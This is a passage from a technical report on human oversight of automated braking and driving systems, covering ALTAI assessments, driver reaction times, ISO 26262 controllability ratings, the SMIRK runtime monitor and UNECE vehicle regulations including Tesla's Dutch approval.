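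The marketplace gave the highest score for transparency even though its senior staff could not answer several questions about how the recommender worked. The researchers had no full description of the recommender's architecture and no documentation of its training data, performance tests, bias analyses or security tests. They chose not to ask the vendor for these because they wanted to work with the information a typical buyer has. The study therefore does not show that the vendor would have refused.

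The web tool made the problem worse. It has no "don't know" option, so the assessors had to guess, and it offers little support for marking a question as irrelevant or recording an assumption. Tokas and colleagues cannot separate the effects of missing information, vague questions and different values. Four assessments of one component are too few to show how much ALTAI scores usually vary, but they are a good reason not to treat a score as a measurement.

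The study also affects how much weight to give the SMIRK assessment. Its authors all worked from one shared draft, so their agreement does not show that independent assessors would reach the same verdicts.

Tokas and colleagues rate the reliability of their findings as low for critical fields such as transport. They expect the lessons about the process to carry over, such as which skills and information an assessment needs, but not the scores or specific concerns. They found ALTAI most suitable for clearly bounded systems that an organisation develops itself or fully understands, and whose use is critical enough for questions about safety and stopping the system to make sense. A pedestrian detector is critical enough, but they found ALTAI less suitable for parts that a manufacturer buys and embeds in a larger product, as a car maker does with the detector.

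A car maker that buys a detector as a sealed unit is likely to have the same information gap as the marketplace, leaving it no better able to answer questions about the detector's training data. It should bring the supplier into the assessment and record "don't know" as an answer. It can then turn each "don't know" into a request under the development interface agreement.

Some of the difficulties are specific to the shopping service. The ALTAI tool recommended a "stop button", which made little sense for an online shop but is a relevant design question for automatic braking. Car makers are also in a stronger position to demand information from suppliers. The marketplace could use its recommender without knowing how the vendor had tested it, whereas a car maker that follows ISO 26262 needs safety evidence for the parts it uses. The supplier may still withhold the training data as a trade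 secret.

Guessing is also more dangerous in a car than in a recommender, where a wrong guess may leave poor or discriminatory suggestions in place. In a car, a wrong guess about a detector could end up in the safety case the car maker relies on when it releases the car. If the supplier has no figures on how often its detector misses children at dusk, the car maker should test this itself or exclude dusk from the design domain.

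## Where a human can intervene in automatic braking or steering

A car maker can intervene months or years before a car encounters a pedestrian, for example by excluding dusk from a detector's design domain, while a driver may have only a second or two. A claim of human oversight is therefore hard to judge unless it specifies who can intervene, when, and whether they have enough time to change the outcome.

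### Seven points at which a person can act

| Point | Who acts | When | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design approval | Engineers and assessors | Months or years before | The design domain, the thresholds, whether to release the function |
| Activation | Driver | Before or during the trip | Whether the function is on |
| Monitoring | Driver | While the function works | Nothing directly, but the driver may notice an error |
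| Override | Driver | During the braking or steering | The command itself |
| Takeover | Driver | Over several seconds | Who is driving |
| Fleet monitoring | Engineers at either company | Days to months after | What the companies know about errors |
| Recall or update | Manufacturer, with the supplier | Weeks to months after | The function in every car |

All seven can apply to a lane-centring system, which steers continuously to keep the car in its lane. In a generic system assessed by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, the driver switches lane centring on and off with a button, and may also suspend it by steering sharply, braking or using the turn signal. Manufacturers have not standardised how their systems respond to these actions, so a driver who changes cars can't assume that touching the brake will stop the automatic steering. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic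 Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulated Level 2 car whose automation switched off when the driver turned the wheel by at least 5° or pressed either pedal.

Emergency braking offers the driver fewer opportunities to intervene. The driver has nothing to supervise beforehand and, being already at the wheel, nothing to take over. During the event, the driver can only override the system.

An update can correct an error in thousands of cars, but it can also introduce new errors. Borg and colleagues cite the machine learning principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which means that retraining a network on a few more images can make its other predictions worse. Their fictional supplier, Company X, would therefore run automated tests on each new model before using it.

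### How much time a driver has

Time-to-collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A car travelling at speed v and braking with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it can avoid a stationary obstacle by braking only if it starts when the time-to-collision is at least v/(2a).

The figures below assume that the driver gets an alert at 4 seconds, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. These inputs are illustrative, not measurements of a particular car or driver.

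| Speed | Distance at the alert | Latest start of braking | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 56 m | 0.9 s before impact | 1.6 s |
| 70 km/h | 78 m | 1.2 s before impact | 1.3 s |
| 100 km/h | 111 m | 1.7 s before impact | 0.8 s |

A driver who needs 5 seconds to re-engage cannot brake in time at any speed, because the car reaches the obstacle a second before the driver is ready. Road conditions matter almost as much. If a wet road halves the deceleration, the attentive driver has 0.8 seconds to spare at 50 km/h but is about a second too late at 100 km/h.

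*Agonising Over ASILS* (Ellims and Monkhouse, 2018) cites driver brake reaction times from 0.32 seconds to more than 4 seconds, and research in which many drivers did not brake at all in an emergency.

A pedestrian may also appear less than 4 seconds before impact. In both of SMIRK's simulated collisions, the pedestrian started close to the car. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which hit them at almost full speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking cut the car's speed from 40 to 11 km/h. A human intervening that late could not have done much better.

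### Which forms of oversight are possible

Human-in-the-loop oversight would require the driver to approve each braking command. At 50 km/h on a dry road, an attentive driver who sees a pedestrian would have just enough time to do this, but approval would be pointless because the driver could brake instead. A distracted driver, whom the system could help most, would not approve the command in time.

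Letting the driver cancel braking after it has started is more practical, but it does little to prevent a phantom stop at low speed. In the 1.5 seconds the driver takes to react, full braking slows a car by 43 km/h, from 50 km/h to about 7 km/h or from 100 km/h to about 57 km/h. At the higher speed, cancelling the braking could still prevent a rear-end collision.

For emergency braking, a supplier can truthfully claim that people are in command of whether the function is used. It can also claim that engineers are on the loop if they receive data from the cars. Neither form of oversight will stop an individual mistake in its first second.

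The manufacturer can give the driver more time to intervene by separating the warning from the braking. In every scenario with a pedestrian, SMIRK applied full braking as soon as the time-to-collision fell below 4 seconds. At 50 km/h, that is about 3 seconds earlier than necessary on a dry road. If the system warned at 4 seconds and braked later, an attentive driver could act first and the detector would have more images to work with, but there would be less margin for a wet road or weak brakes.

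### How ISO 26262 credits the driver

ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electronics, takes into account controllability, which is people's ability to avoid a specified harm by reacting in time. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy for automated mobility, notes that these people can include passengers and others near the vehicle.

Engineers rate controllability from C0 to C3, severity from S0 to S3, and exposure (the likelihood of being in a situation where the fault would be dangerous) from E0 to E4. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a simple rule for combining the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives integrity level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or a zero in any rating, gives no integrity level.

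| Class | Meaning | Share of drivers who can avoid the harm | Level at highest severity and exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No figure | None |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | D |

An assumption about drivers can therefore lower the integrity level by two steps or more, which allows less rigorous development. Such assumptions are hard to prove. Even if every driver in a test avoids the harm, the test needs 29 drivers to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of all drivers could avoid it, and 299 drivers to show that at least 99% could. Ellims and Monkhouse complain that the standard gives examples of controllable situations but little guidance on how to build the evidence for a rating.

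The rating also depends on the kind of error. Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as highly controllable and phantom braking as hardly controllable at all, and NHTSA's ratings for lane centring follow a similar pattern:

| Hazard | Level 1, or Level 2 with an engaged driver | Level 2 with a disengaged driver, or Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The system switches off unexpectedly | B | D |
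| The system steers too little | B | D |
| The system steers too much | D | D |

An engaged driver can supply missing steering or braking more easily than they can undo a strong but wrong command. NHTSA rated excessive steering without assuming any limit on the system's force. In practice, a manufacturer can cap the steering torque, for example at 3 newton-metres, so that the driver can overpower it, though the cap limits how sharp a bend the system can handle.

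Ellims and Monkhouse, who worked for a maker of in-wheel electric motors, show why such limits can work. A fault in one motor pulls the car sideways, and drivers correct this by reflex, as they would in a gust of wind. In 89 test runs with deliberate faults, drivers generally reacted in under half a second. A supplier can rely on that reflex if it keeps the disturbance small enough, but not on a similar reflex in an unfamiliar emergency, where people may freeze or brake too late.

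The driver in these ratings is supposed to be paying attention. *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* (Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid, 2020) traces this assumption to the control systems of the 1990s, when the driver was always part of the control loop. The paper cites research suggesting that automation can impair a driver's ability to spot hazards, react and re-engage. NHTSA therefore assessed Level 2 twice, once with an engaged driver and once with the misuse it considered foreseeable. A supplier that reports only the rating for an engaged driver omits misuse that its customer should expect.

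### When nobody is driving

NHTSA assumes C3 at automation Levels 4 and 5, partly because some of these vehicles may have no steering wheel or pedals. For emergency braking, this assumption changes the rating of a missed pedestrian much more than that of phantom braking. If both hazards had the highest severity and exposure, removing the driver would raise a missed pedestrian from ASIL B to ASIL D, while phantom braking would already be at ASIL D.

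C3 also ranges from hazards that 85% of drivers could control to hazards that nobody could. Two designs can therefore have the same rating even though one depends on a person far more than the other.

The stricter ratings also affect parts unrelated to AI. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that when an automated system relies on existing vehicle parts, those parts must meet higher requirements than their designers planned for. The vehicle also needs enough redundancy that no single fault prevents it from reaching a minimal risk condition, such as a stop in a safe place.

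Shah and Ibarra (2025), in *Controllability and Driving Automation*, describe the resulting dilemma for suppliers whose parts work exactly as before. These suppliers can accept the worst-case rating, which raises costs and makes parts harder to reuse, or classify the risk another way and no longer conform to the standard. Shah and Ibarra would prefer a new definition of controllability, but warn that it must not introduce new risks.

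*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the driver's reaction with "transferability", the vehicle's ability to pass control to a fallback mechanism and reach a safe state before a fault causes harm. Engineers would record how long the vehicle takes to detect the fault, start the fallback and reach the safe state. They would also record where it stops and how often it succeeds. Transferability classes run from T0 (a seamless transfer to a redundant system) to T3 (no achievable fallback).

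The most useful part of the proposal compares the fallback that engineers designed with the one a vehicle can achieve on a particular road. Suppose a truck's design is classed as T1 because the truck can pull onto the hard shoulder. If the shoulder is blocked, the truck may only be able to stop in its lane, which could put it in T2. The company would have to respond to a gap of one class by qualifying its claim, gathering more evidence or restricting the design domain. A gap of two or more would invalidate the claim for those conditions.

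Shinde and colleagues also propose measuring how well other road users can predict what the vehicle will do. They present this as an extension of controllability, which they interpret as concerning the driver. But the definition in FAME's taxonomy already includes people near the vehicle, so a pedestrian who can step out of the way counts even when nobody is driving. The classes have no fixed pass marks yet, so companies would have to set them for each type of vehicle and design domain.

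### How a runtime monitor decides

A runtime monitor can check the network's input or output much faster than a person can while the car is driving. In SMIRK's system tests, processing an image took a median of 22 milliseconds and a maximum of 52. At 50 km/h, a car travels less than a metre in 52 milliseconds, compared with 21 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver takes to react.

SMIRK's monitor, the safety cage, calculates an anomaly score, which is the average squared difference between an image and the autoencoder's copy of it. If the score exceeds 0.004, the monitor rejects the image as too unlike the training data. Lowering the threshold would make the monitor reject more good images, and raising it would make it accept more bad ones.

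How much of the camera image the monitor receives matters as much as the threshold. Borg and colleagues first gave it the whole image. This looked promising for detecting major changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but the background hid the differences between a pedestrian and a simple shape. Using only the area around the detected object worked better for rejecting objects. A supplier that wants both to reject phantom pedestrians and to tell the driver about fog may therefore need two monitors.

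The monitor was also unreliable at close range, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 metres away. An object that first appears closer than that gets no anomaly check. This matters little for a stationary object when the car is travelling at 50 km/h, because the car needs about 12 metres to stop. It matters more at lower speeds, when there may still be time to brake.

The measured cost of the monitor depended heavily on the test images. These are the counts for images within 80 metres:

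| Test images | False positives, detector alone | With monitor | Missed pedestrians, detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test set (105,588 images) | 444 | 13 | 173 | 193 |
| Independent test set (158,066 images) | 330 | 23 | 210 | 2,972 |

The monitor caused only 20 additional misses on the developers' images. On the independent images, it added misses about 90 times as often, mostly because it rejected the construction worker. A supplier that reported only the developers' results would have badly misled the car maker about how often the monitor adds misses.

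The safety case also gives two different values for one limit. The written requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the component must not miss a pedestrian more than once, so at most 1% of sequences may fail. The results table allows 3%. With the monitor, 2.3% of sequences in the independent test failed, which meets only the limit in the table. With the detector alone, 0.13% failed, which meets both limits.

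All these tests used simulated images, and the monitor rejected every object it was supposed to reject, but those objects were simple shapes such as cubes and pyramids. This is limited evidence of how it would perform on a real road, where a poster, a reflection or a shadow might cause a false pedestrian detection.

### Newer monitors and the cost of waiting

SMIRK's monitor runs only after a detection, so it can prevent braking but never cause it, even when the detector has missed a person. *TRIM* (2026) addresses this gap for detectors that use lidar, a laser sensor. Its monitor looks for signs of missed objects in simple statistics about the detector's internal activity over several frames. In tests on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, it distinguished failures better than an otherwise matched monitor that used a single frame. *TRIM* presents the monitor as a lightweight warning signal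 and does not claim that it can assure safety alone.

Several frames may show a pattern that a single frame does not, such as a pedestrian gradually disappearing behind a parked van. But collecting them delays the alert. If a monitor needed five frames at ten frames a second, the delay would be half a second. In the earlier example, the attentive driver would then have 1.1 seconds to spare at 50 km/h and less than 0.3 seconds at 100 km/h.

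Researchers measure this trade-off with two quantities, which *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines for software that predicts where other road users will go. Detection delay is the time between entering unfamiliar conditions and raising the alarm. Mean time to false alarm is the average time the monitor runs in familiar conditions before raising an alarm by mistake. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) notes that stricter control of false alarms often means later detection. Both papers' methods compare predictions with what road users then did, so they can't measure an error until some time has passed.

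A false alarm rate that looks tiny per image can be too high for a car. A monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects one in 10,000 raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes. To reduce that to one every 100 hours of driving, it could wrongly reject only one image in 3.6 million. A monitor like SMIRK's, which runs only when a collision seems likely, has far fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

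### What happens after a rejection

A monitor that rejects an image needs a fallback, because a pedestrian may still be in the car's path. Based on the time budget, SMIRK's planned handover request could come within a fraction of a second of the 4-second mark. An attentive driver at 50 km/h would then have about 1.6 seconds to spare, but a driver who needs 5 seconds would be too late.

The "handover" message would also be better described as a collision warning, since the driver is already driving. It would be of some use even if the object is not a pedestrian, because the radar has already found something in the car's path. It would work better if the car gave it as soon as the radar detected the danger, without waiting for the monitor's result. The published design includes no warning, so after a rejection SMIRK just does not brake.

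SMIRK could also recheck objects it has rejected. At 50 km/h and ten images a second, the camera takes about 31 more images between the 4-second mark and the last moment for braking, but SMIRK doesn't use them. Its developers chose this rule because each scenario has only one object. Checking later images might save a pedestrian whom the monitor had wrongly rejected, but it would also give a false detection more chances to pass the monitor. The system could also brake gently while rechecking, but SMIRK's first version can only brake at full power.

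The right fallback depends on who is driving. If an attentive driver is at the wheel, a warning alone may be acceptable. A Level 4 car has to slow down or stop by itself, so each false rejection can cause an unnecessary stop in traffic.

### When an override causes harm

An override lets a person correct the machine's mistakes but also interfere when it is acting correctly. NHTSA's analysis of lane centring lists 48 control actions that could lead to a hazard in some circumstances. Twenty-one of them are the driver's, such as switching the system on or off at the wrong time or failing to resume steering.

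A driver can also override the system by accident. A 5° steering threshold is easy to reach on purpose, but a startled driver might reach it too and cancel a manoeuvre that was about to avoid a collision. For emergency braking, the equivalent mistake is pressing the accelerator in panic.

A driver who is disconnected from the steering during an automatic swerve cannot disrupt a good manoeuvre or correct a bad one. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020) describes a simulator experiment on this trade-off, with 48 drivers split equally among three designs. In two, the steering wheel stayed connected and the automation resisted the driver's input either weakly or strongly. In the third, the car disconnected the driver from the steering during the manoeuvre but still provided feedback. The automation steered left around an obstacle,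 except in the last trial, when it stayed idle for half of each group.

Automatic deactivation creates a different danger. To make drivers supervise, some lane-centring systems switch off if the driver seems inattentive, which can happen within five seconds according to one owner's manual that NHTSA cites. If the driver is asleep or ill, nobody is then steering, and in some designs the speed control keeps working. Other designs bring the car to a stop, which is safer when the driver does not react.

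These risks are a good reason not to make every override as easy as possible, but a weaker reason to have no override at all, because excessive steering is a level D hazard even with an engaged driver, and the driver may be the only one who can correct it. VDA's objection that human oversight could delay emergency braking applies most strongly to requiring approval beforehand, since an override does not delay the start of braking. A manufacturer could reduce accidental cancellations by requiring a firm, sustained press of the accelerator, but would have to test whether drivers who face a phantom stop at motorway speed can do that in time.

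## Driver supervision and takeover in vehicle regulations

A new car model needs type approval in Europe, and many of the technical rules come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations writes them for dozens of countries. These rules limit how manufacturers can design overrides and set requirements for human oversight that an approval authority can check, such as the force a driver needs to override the steering or how long they can look away before the car warns them.

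| UN Regulation | Function | What the person does | If the person does not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | Emergency braking | Drives the whole time | The car brakes |
| 171 | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Supervises and can intervene at any moment | The car warns, then stops |
| 157 | Automated lane keeping (Level 3) | Stays available to take over | The car asks for a takeover, then stops |
| 185 | Automated driving, including driverless cars | Takes over on request, or has no driving role | The system has to reach a safe state by itself |

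The manufacturer applies for the approval, so these rules reach the supplier of an AI component through its customer's specifications.

### Emergency braking

UN Regulation 152 covers emergency braking in cars and vans. The driver must be able to interrupt both the collision warning and the braking with a positive action that shows awareness of the emergency, such as fully pressing the accelerator or using the indicator. The manufacturer gives the testers a list of the actions that interrupt the system. Nobody has to approve the braking beforehand, so the rule avoids the delay that VDA feared from the AI Act.

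The driver can use this power to end a phantom stop but rarely has time to prevent one. For a car ahead, the system must normally warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, about half of the 1.5 seconds that an attentive driver took to react in the earlier example. For a pedestrian, the warning may come as late as the start of braking.

Manufacturers may also let drivers switch the function off. If they do, switching it off must take at least two deliberate actions and be impossible above 10 km/h. A warning light stays on while the function is off, and the function comes back on when the driver next starts the car.

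For SMIRK, the ALTAI question about aborting an operation was left to the manufacturer. A manufacturer that seeks approval under Regulation 152 must give the driver a way to cancel the braking, but can choose how.

### Driver assistance

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed together while the driver supervises. The driver remains responsible throughout.

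The Regulation's requirements have three strengths, depending on their wording. If the system "shall" do something, it must do it in every relevant test. If it "shall aim to" do something, it may sometimes fail because of circumstances. If it "shall be designed to" do something, assessors mostly examine the design, because performance is hard to test directly.

The Regulation only requires the system to "aim to" detect that it has left its "system boundaries", which are much like the limits of an operational design domain. The manufacturer must document every declared boundary that the system cannot detect, and justify to the authority why the gap does not affect safety. A detector's supplier is often the only company that knows which boundaries it cannot detect. If the supplier's safety manual omits the detector's failure to recognise thick fog, for example, the manufacturer may give the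 authority an incomplete list.

#### Hands, eyes and seconds

The car has to monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and whether their eyes are on an area relevant to driving, which excludes the dashboard. If the driver stops paying attention, the warnings escalate. Adding up the limits in the original version of the Regulation gives the latest time for each step at speeds above 10 km/h:

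| Step | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is watching the road | 5 s |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 15 s, or 20 s | 8 s |
| Alert to take direct control | No separate limit | 13 s |
| Start of the automatic response that stops the car | 25 s, or 30 s | 18 s |

Manufacturers can design the system to respond sooner or skip steps. At 130 km/h, a car that waits as long as allowed travels about 180 metres before the first alert telling the driver to look up and 650 metres before it begins to stop.

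Five seconds is also longer than the 4-second emergency in the earlier braking example, so a driver who looked away just before it began could hit the pedestrian before the first request to look up. The Regulation partly covers this case by requiring every car with such a system to have emergency braking too, which the assistance system must not suppress. But Borg and colleagues' safety case for emergency braking relies on an attentive driver to brake for pedestrians the detector misses. Each safeguard backs up the other, and both can fail if the driver is looking at a phone when the detector misses someone.

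A glance back at the road can count as renewed attention after as little as 0.2 seconds, although manufacturers need a strategy for drivers who keep looking away. UNECE acknowledges that the monitoring cannot directly assess whether the driver is concentrating on the road. Gaze monitoring usually relies on a camera and a trained model, so the rule for supervising one AI component tends to introduce a second one. If that model misreads the gaze of a driver in sunglasses, the warnings may never start.

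If a driver ignores the warnings more than once and the car begins its automatic stop each time, the driver cannot use the system again until the car is restarted.

#### Overriding and confirming

Under Regulation 171, the driver can switch the system off at any time. The driver's steering overrides the system's, and the effort needed must not exceed 50 newtons. Braking harder than the system overrides its speed control, which then stays off until the driver takes a separate action. Pressing the accelerator also overrides speed control, but the system resumes afterwards. A driver who changes cars can rely on these responses, unlike with the lane-centring systems that NHTSA studied in the United States.

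Manoeuvres such as lane changes can begin in three ways. The driver can order the manoeuvre, the system can propose it and wait for confirmation, or the system can initiate it after notifying the driver, where possible at least 3 seconds ahead. In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the driver can only veto the car's action, and has to be watching to do so.

The original Regulation left most of the clauses on system-initiated manoeuvres and hands-off driving blank, for later amendments to fill. In January 2026 a UNECE working party adopted a draft "02 series" of amendments and sent it to the World Forum for a vote in June. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the draft allows system-initiated manoeuvres with hands off the wheel on motorways, and with hands on the wheel on all roads. The Council, a road safety group, objects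 that more capable systems make drivers less attentive, and that a driver who is looking at the road may not be ready to act.

Governments also had doubts. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records Norway's reservation that the changes may bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, although it welcomed the stricter driver monitoring. China asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before extending them. The chair of the drafting group replied that each phase adds new uses and does not respond to safety deficiencies. This explains why the amendments come so often, but not whether anyone had evaluated the earlier versions. The chair of the working party then invited delegations to send safety data.

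### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

The main European test of these rules is Tesla's Full Self-Driving Supervised, a Level 2 system that handles most driving on motorways and city streets. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on 10 April 2026, which CNA's *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe* describes as the technology's first regulatory approval in Europe. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be able to take over immediately. If they are persistently inattentive, the car temporarily locks them out of the system.

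The system does not fully comply with Regulation 171. As Jakobi explains in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the approval therefore uses Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval Regulation, which allows an exemption for new technology if it provides an equivalent level of safety. An Article 39 approval is provisional and at first valid only in the country that grants it. Other member states can recognise it individually until the EU decides for all of them.

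RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes the evidence behind the approval. The authority made more than 1,000 test runs, and testing took over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads. It also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system to data from recent Teslas without it. Tesla must now report monthly instead of yearly. By the time of the explanation, which followed a parliamentary debate in June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

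This is a serious test programme, but the public can't judge much of it. RDW does not define a relevant incident, and it withholds some information because manufacturers share commercially sensitive material. Even if the count is right, zero incidents in 24 million kilometres only rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one per 8 million kilometres. Fatal crashes are much rarer than that. RDW also first called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems because of its strict driver monitoring, but later called it "at least as safe".

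The most concrete dispute was over speed. Drivers could set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, but Regulation 171 forbids letting the driver set a default offset above the limit the system has determined. In September, *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (ETSC, 2026) urged the Commission and member states to reject the function. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany's transport minister backed fast EU approval in October, after Tesla had agreed to cap the offset at 10%.

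RDW approved the change on 3 November. According to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026), the offset also returns to zero at every start. On a French motorway with a 130 km/h limit, the highest setting would fall from a theoretical 195 km/h to 143 km/h. The reset arguably means the offset is no longer a "default". But the original Regulation also bars assistance above a country's highest speed limit, so a 143 km/h setting in France would still depend on the exemption.

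Tesla also gave up the name "Full Self-Driving", which German officials considered somewhat misleading. RDW has confirmed that the car's display and manual will now call the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Regulation 171 prohibits manufacturers from describing a system in a way that would mislead customers about its capabilities or level of automation, yet RDW approved the system under the old name in April. The prohibition alone evidently did not lead to the change, which came only once Tesla needed votes from other countries.

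By 2 December, twelve EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), the EU may vote on 15 December. Approval needs the support of at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. Jakobi reports that the Commission still considers technical changes necessary beforehand. Tesla has already made its attention warnings appear earlier and now requires drivers to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. If the proposal fails, the national approvals lapse after six months.

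### Automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads without supervision. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, and amendments later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The driver may stop watching the road but must stay available, and the Regulation defines availability by signs the car can measure.

The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened. The system must also detect at least two separate signs of availability within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of a vehicle control. If it doesn't detect them, it gives a distinctive warning and, at most 15 seconds later, issues a transition demand (a request to take over).

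A transition demand then runs as follows:

1. The system keeps driving while it asks the driver to take over, and suspends any film or other non-driving activity on the car's own screens.
2. It escalates the demand after at most 4 seconds, adding a vibration or other physical signal if the car is moving.
3. If the driver has not responded, it starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand. The car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

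The 10 seconds here are a minimum, because the driver was allowed to look away and needs time to understand the road again. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in that time. The time limits in Regulation 171 are instead maximums, because a car should not go on for long after the driver has stopped supervising it.

The system must be able to drive safely for those 10 seconds, so it has to deal with an imminent collision itself instead of handing it to the driver. If the system or the vehicle fails severely, however, the minimal-risk manoeuvre can begin immediately. Perception suppliers face a much harder requirement here than at Level 2. A detector that recognises fog only once the car is in it may leave too little safe driving time for a proper takeover.

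A driver can also be available without being ready to take over. A driver who is blinking and moving their head may be absorbed in a film, and none of the signs shows how quickly they could respond.

### Driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, two sets of rules for automated driving systems, which do all the driving while they are active. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the two sets are identical but belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, which allows a vehicle approved in one member country to be sold in the others without further checks. The Global Technical Regulation falls under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China and has no such mutual recognition.

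Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under the United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July 2026, countries have six months to object. The Regulation will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted entry into force within about a month of the June vote, but the objection period rules that out. Each country that wants to apply the Global Technical Regulation must do its own rulemaking. Neither set of rules by itself opens public roads to driverless cars (electrive, *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

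#### Users who may have to drive, and users who never do

Some automated features have a fallback user, a person in the vehicle who takes over when the system issues a takeover request, much like the driver in Regulation 157. Others operate with only passengers in the vehicle, or with nobody in it. The manufacturer has to show how the system interacts with any users it has, and how it reaches a safe state if a handover fails or there is no fallback user.

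Following police instructions used to be the driver's task. A British drafting proposal of April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require the system to have a strategy for detecting and responding to orders such as pulling over, giving way or avoiding a particular road, whether they come by siren, light, voice or sign. If there is a fallback user, the system can hand control to them. Otherwise, the manufacturer may rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive the vehicle.

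Regulation 185 also takes a concept from the rules for supervised systems. One of its clauses on users refers to gaze directed at "the driving task relevant area", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Regulation 171 uses the same concept to decide whether a driver is watching the road.

#### An audited organisation and a safety case

According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer is responsible for demonstrating this.

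To get a vehicle approved, a manufacturer needs a safety management system and a safety case. The safety management system is the company's processes for finding and controlling risks from design until the vehicles leave the road. Auditors examine it, so the company has to show before approval that it can handle safety problems. The safety case includes evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the simulation tools must meet their own credibility criteria. After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting how the vehicles perform, and the vehicles must carry data recorders.

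GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's representative told the World Forum the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests. This approach is reasonable because no list of tests could cover every situation that a driverless car will meet, whereas a driver's attention can be checked with a stopwatch and a camera. However, authorities have to exercise much more judgement, and two of them could reach different conclusions about the same safety case.

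UNECE is preparing a guidance and interpretation document to reduce such differences. It puts explanations and examples alongside the rules, including those on users. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the World Forum was due to consider it informally in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027. If both dates hold, Regulation 185 will apply for about two months before the guidance is adopted, and the first applicants and authorities will have only drafts to work from.

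### What replaces the supervising driver

A supervising driver notices errors, corrects some of them in time and is responsible for the result. In a driverless car, no single person or organisation takes over all three roles.

The manufacturer takes over most of the job of noticing problems, which it does by monitoring its fleet. This human-on-the-loop oversight also depends on suppliers, because a manufacturer may see that its cars brake too late at dusk but be unable to tell whether the detector, the radar or the braking logic is responsible. A detector supplier should expect the manufacturer to ask for help with in-service reports for as long as the cars are on the road.

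Remote staff can help when the car can wait, such as at a blocked road or when a police officer is giving instructions. They cannot replace a driver's emergency reactions, because a remote operator who needs 5 seconds to understand a scene is as late as the distracted driver in the earlier example, and also depends on a data connection. In an emergency, the vehicle itself has to make the correction, through runtime monitors, redundant parts and a safe fallback.

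The approval authority decides whether the evidence is good enough, which makes it the main independent human check before the car goes on public roads. It depends largely on evidence that the manufacturer selects, which weakens the check. Mutual recognition weakens it further. When Switzerland asked whether a requirement on authorities' competence also applied to countries that only receive approved vehicles, the United Kingdom's expert replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. Many countries can therefore end up relying on one authority's judgement, and manufacturers have an incentive to apply to the least demanding authority.

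Tesla's Article 39 approval does not automatically apply in other countries. The need for their support coincided with a lower speed margin, a new name and stricter attention warnings. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, has been assessing the system with particular attention to Finnish conditions. By contrast, automatic recognition under Regulation 185 is faster for manufacturers but removes much of this additional review by other countries.

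### The driver's choices

User autonomy enters these rules mainly through what is on or off when the driver starts the car.

| Function | At each start | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking (Regulation 152) | On | Only if the manufacturer allows it, with two deliberate actions and at no more than 10 km/h |
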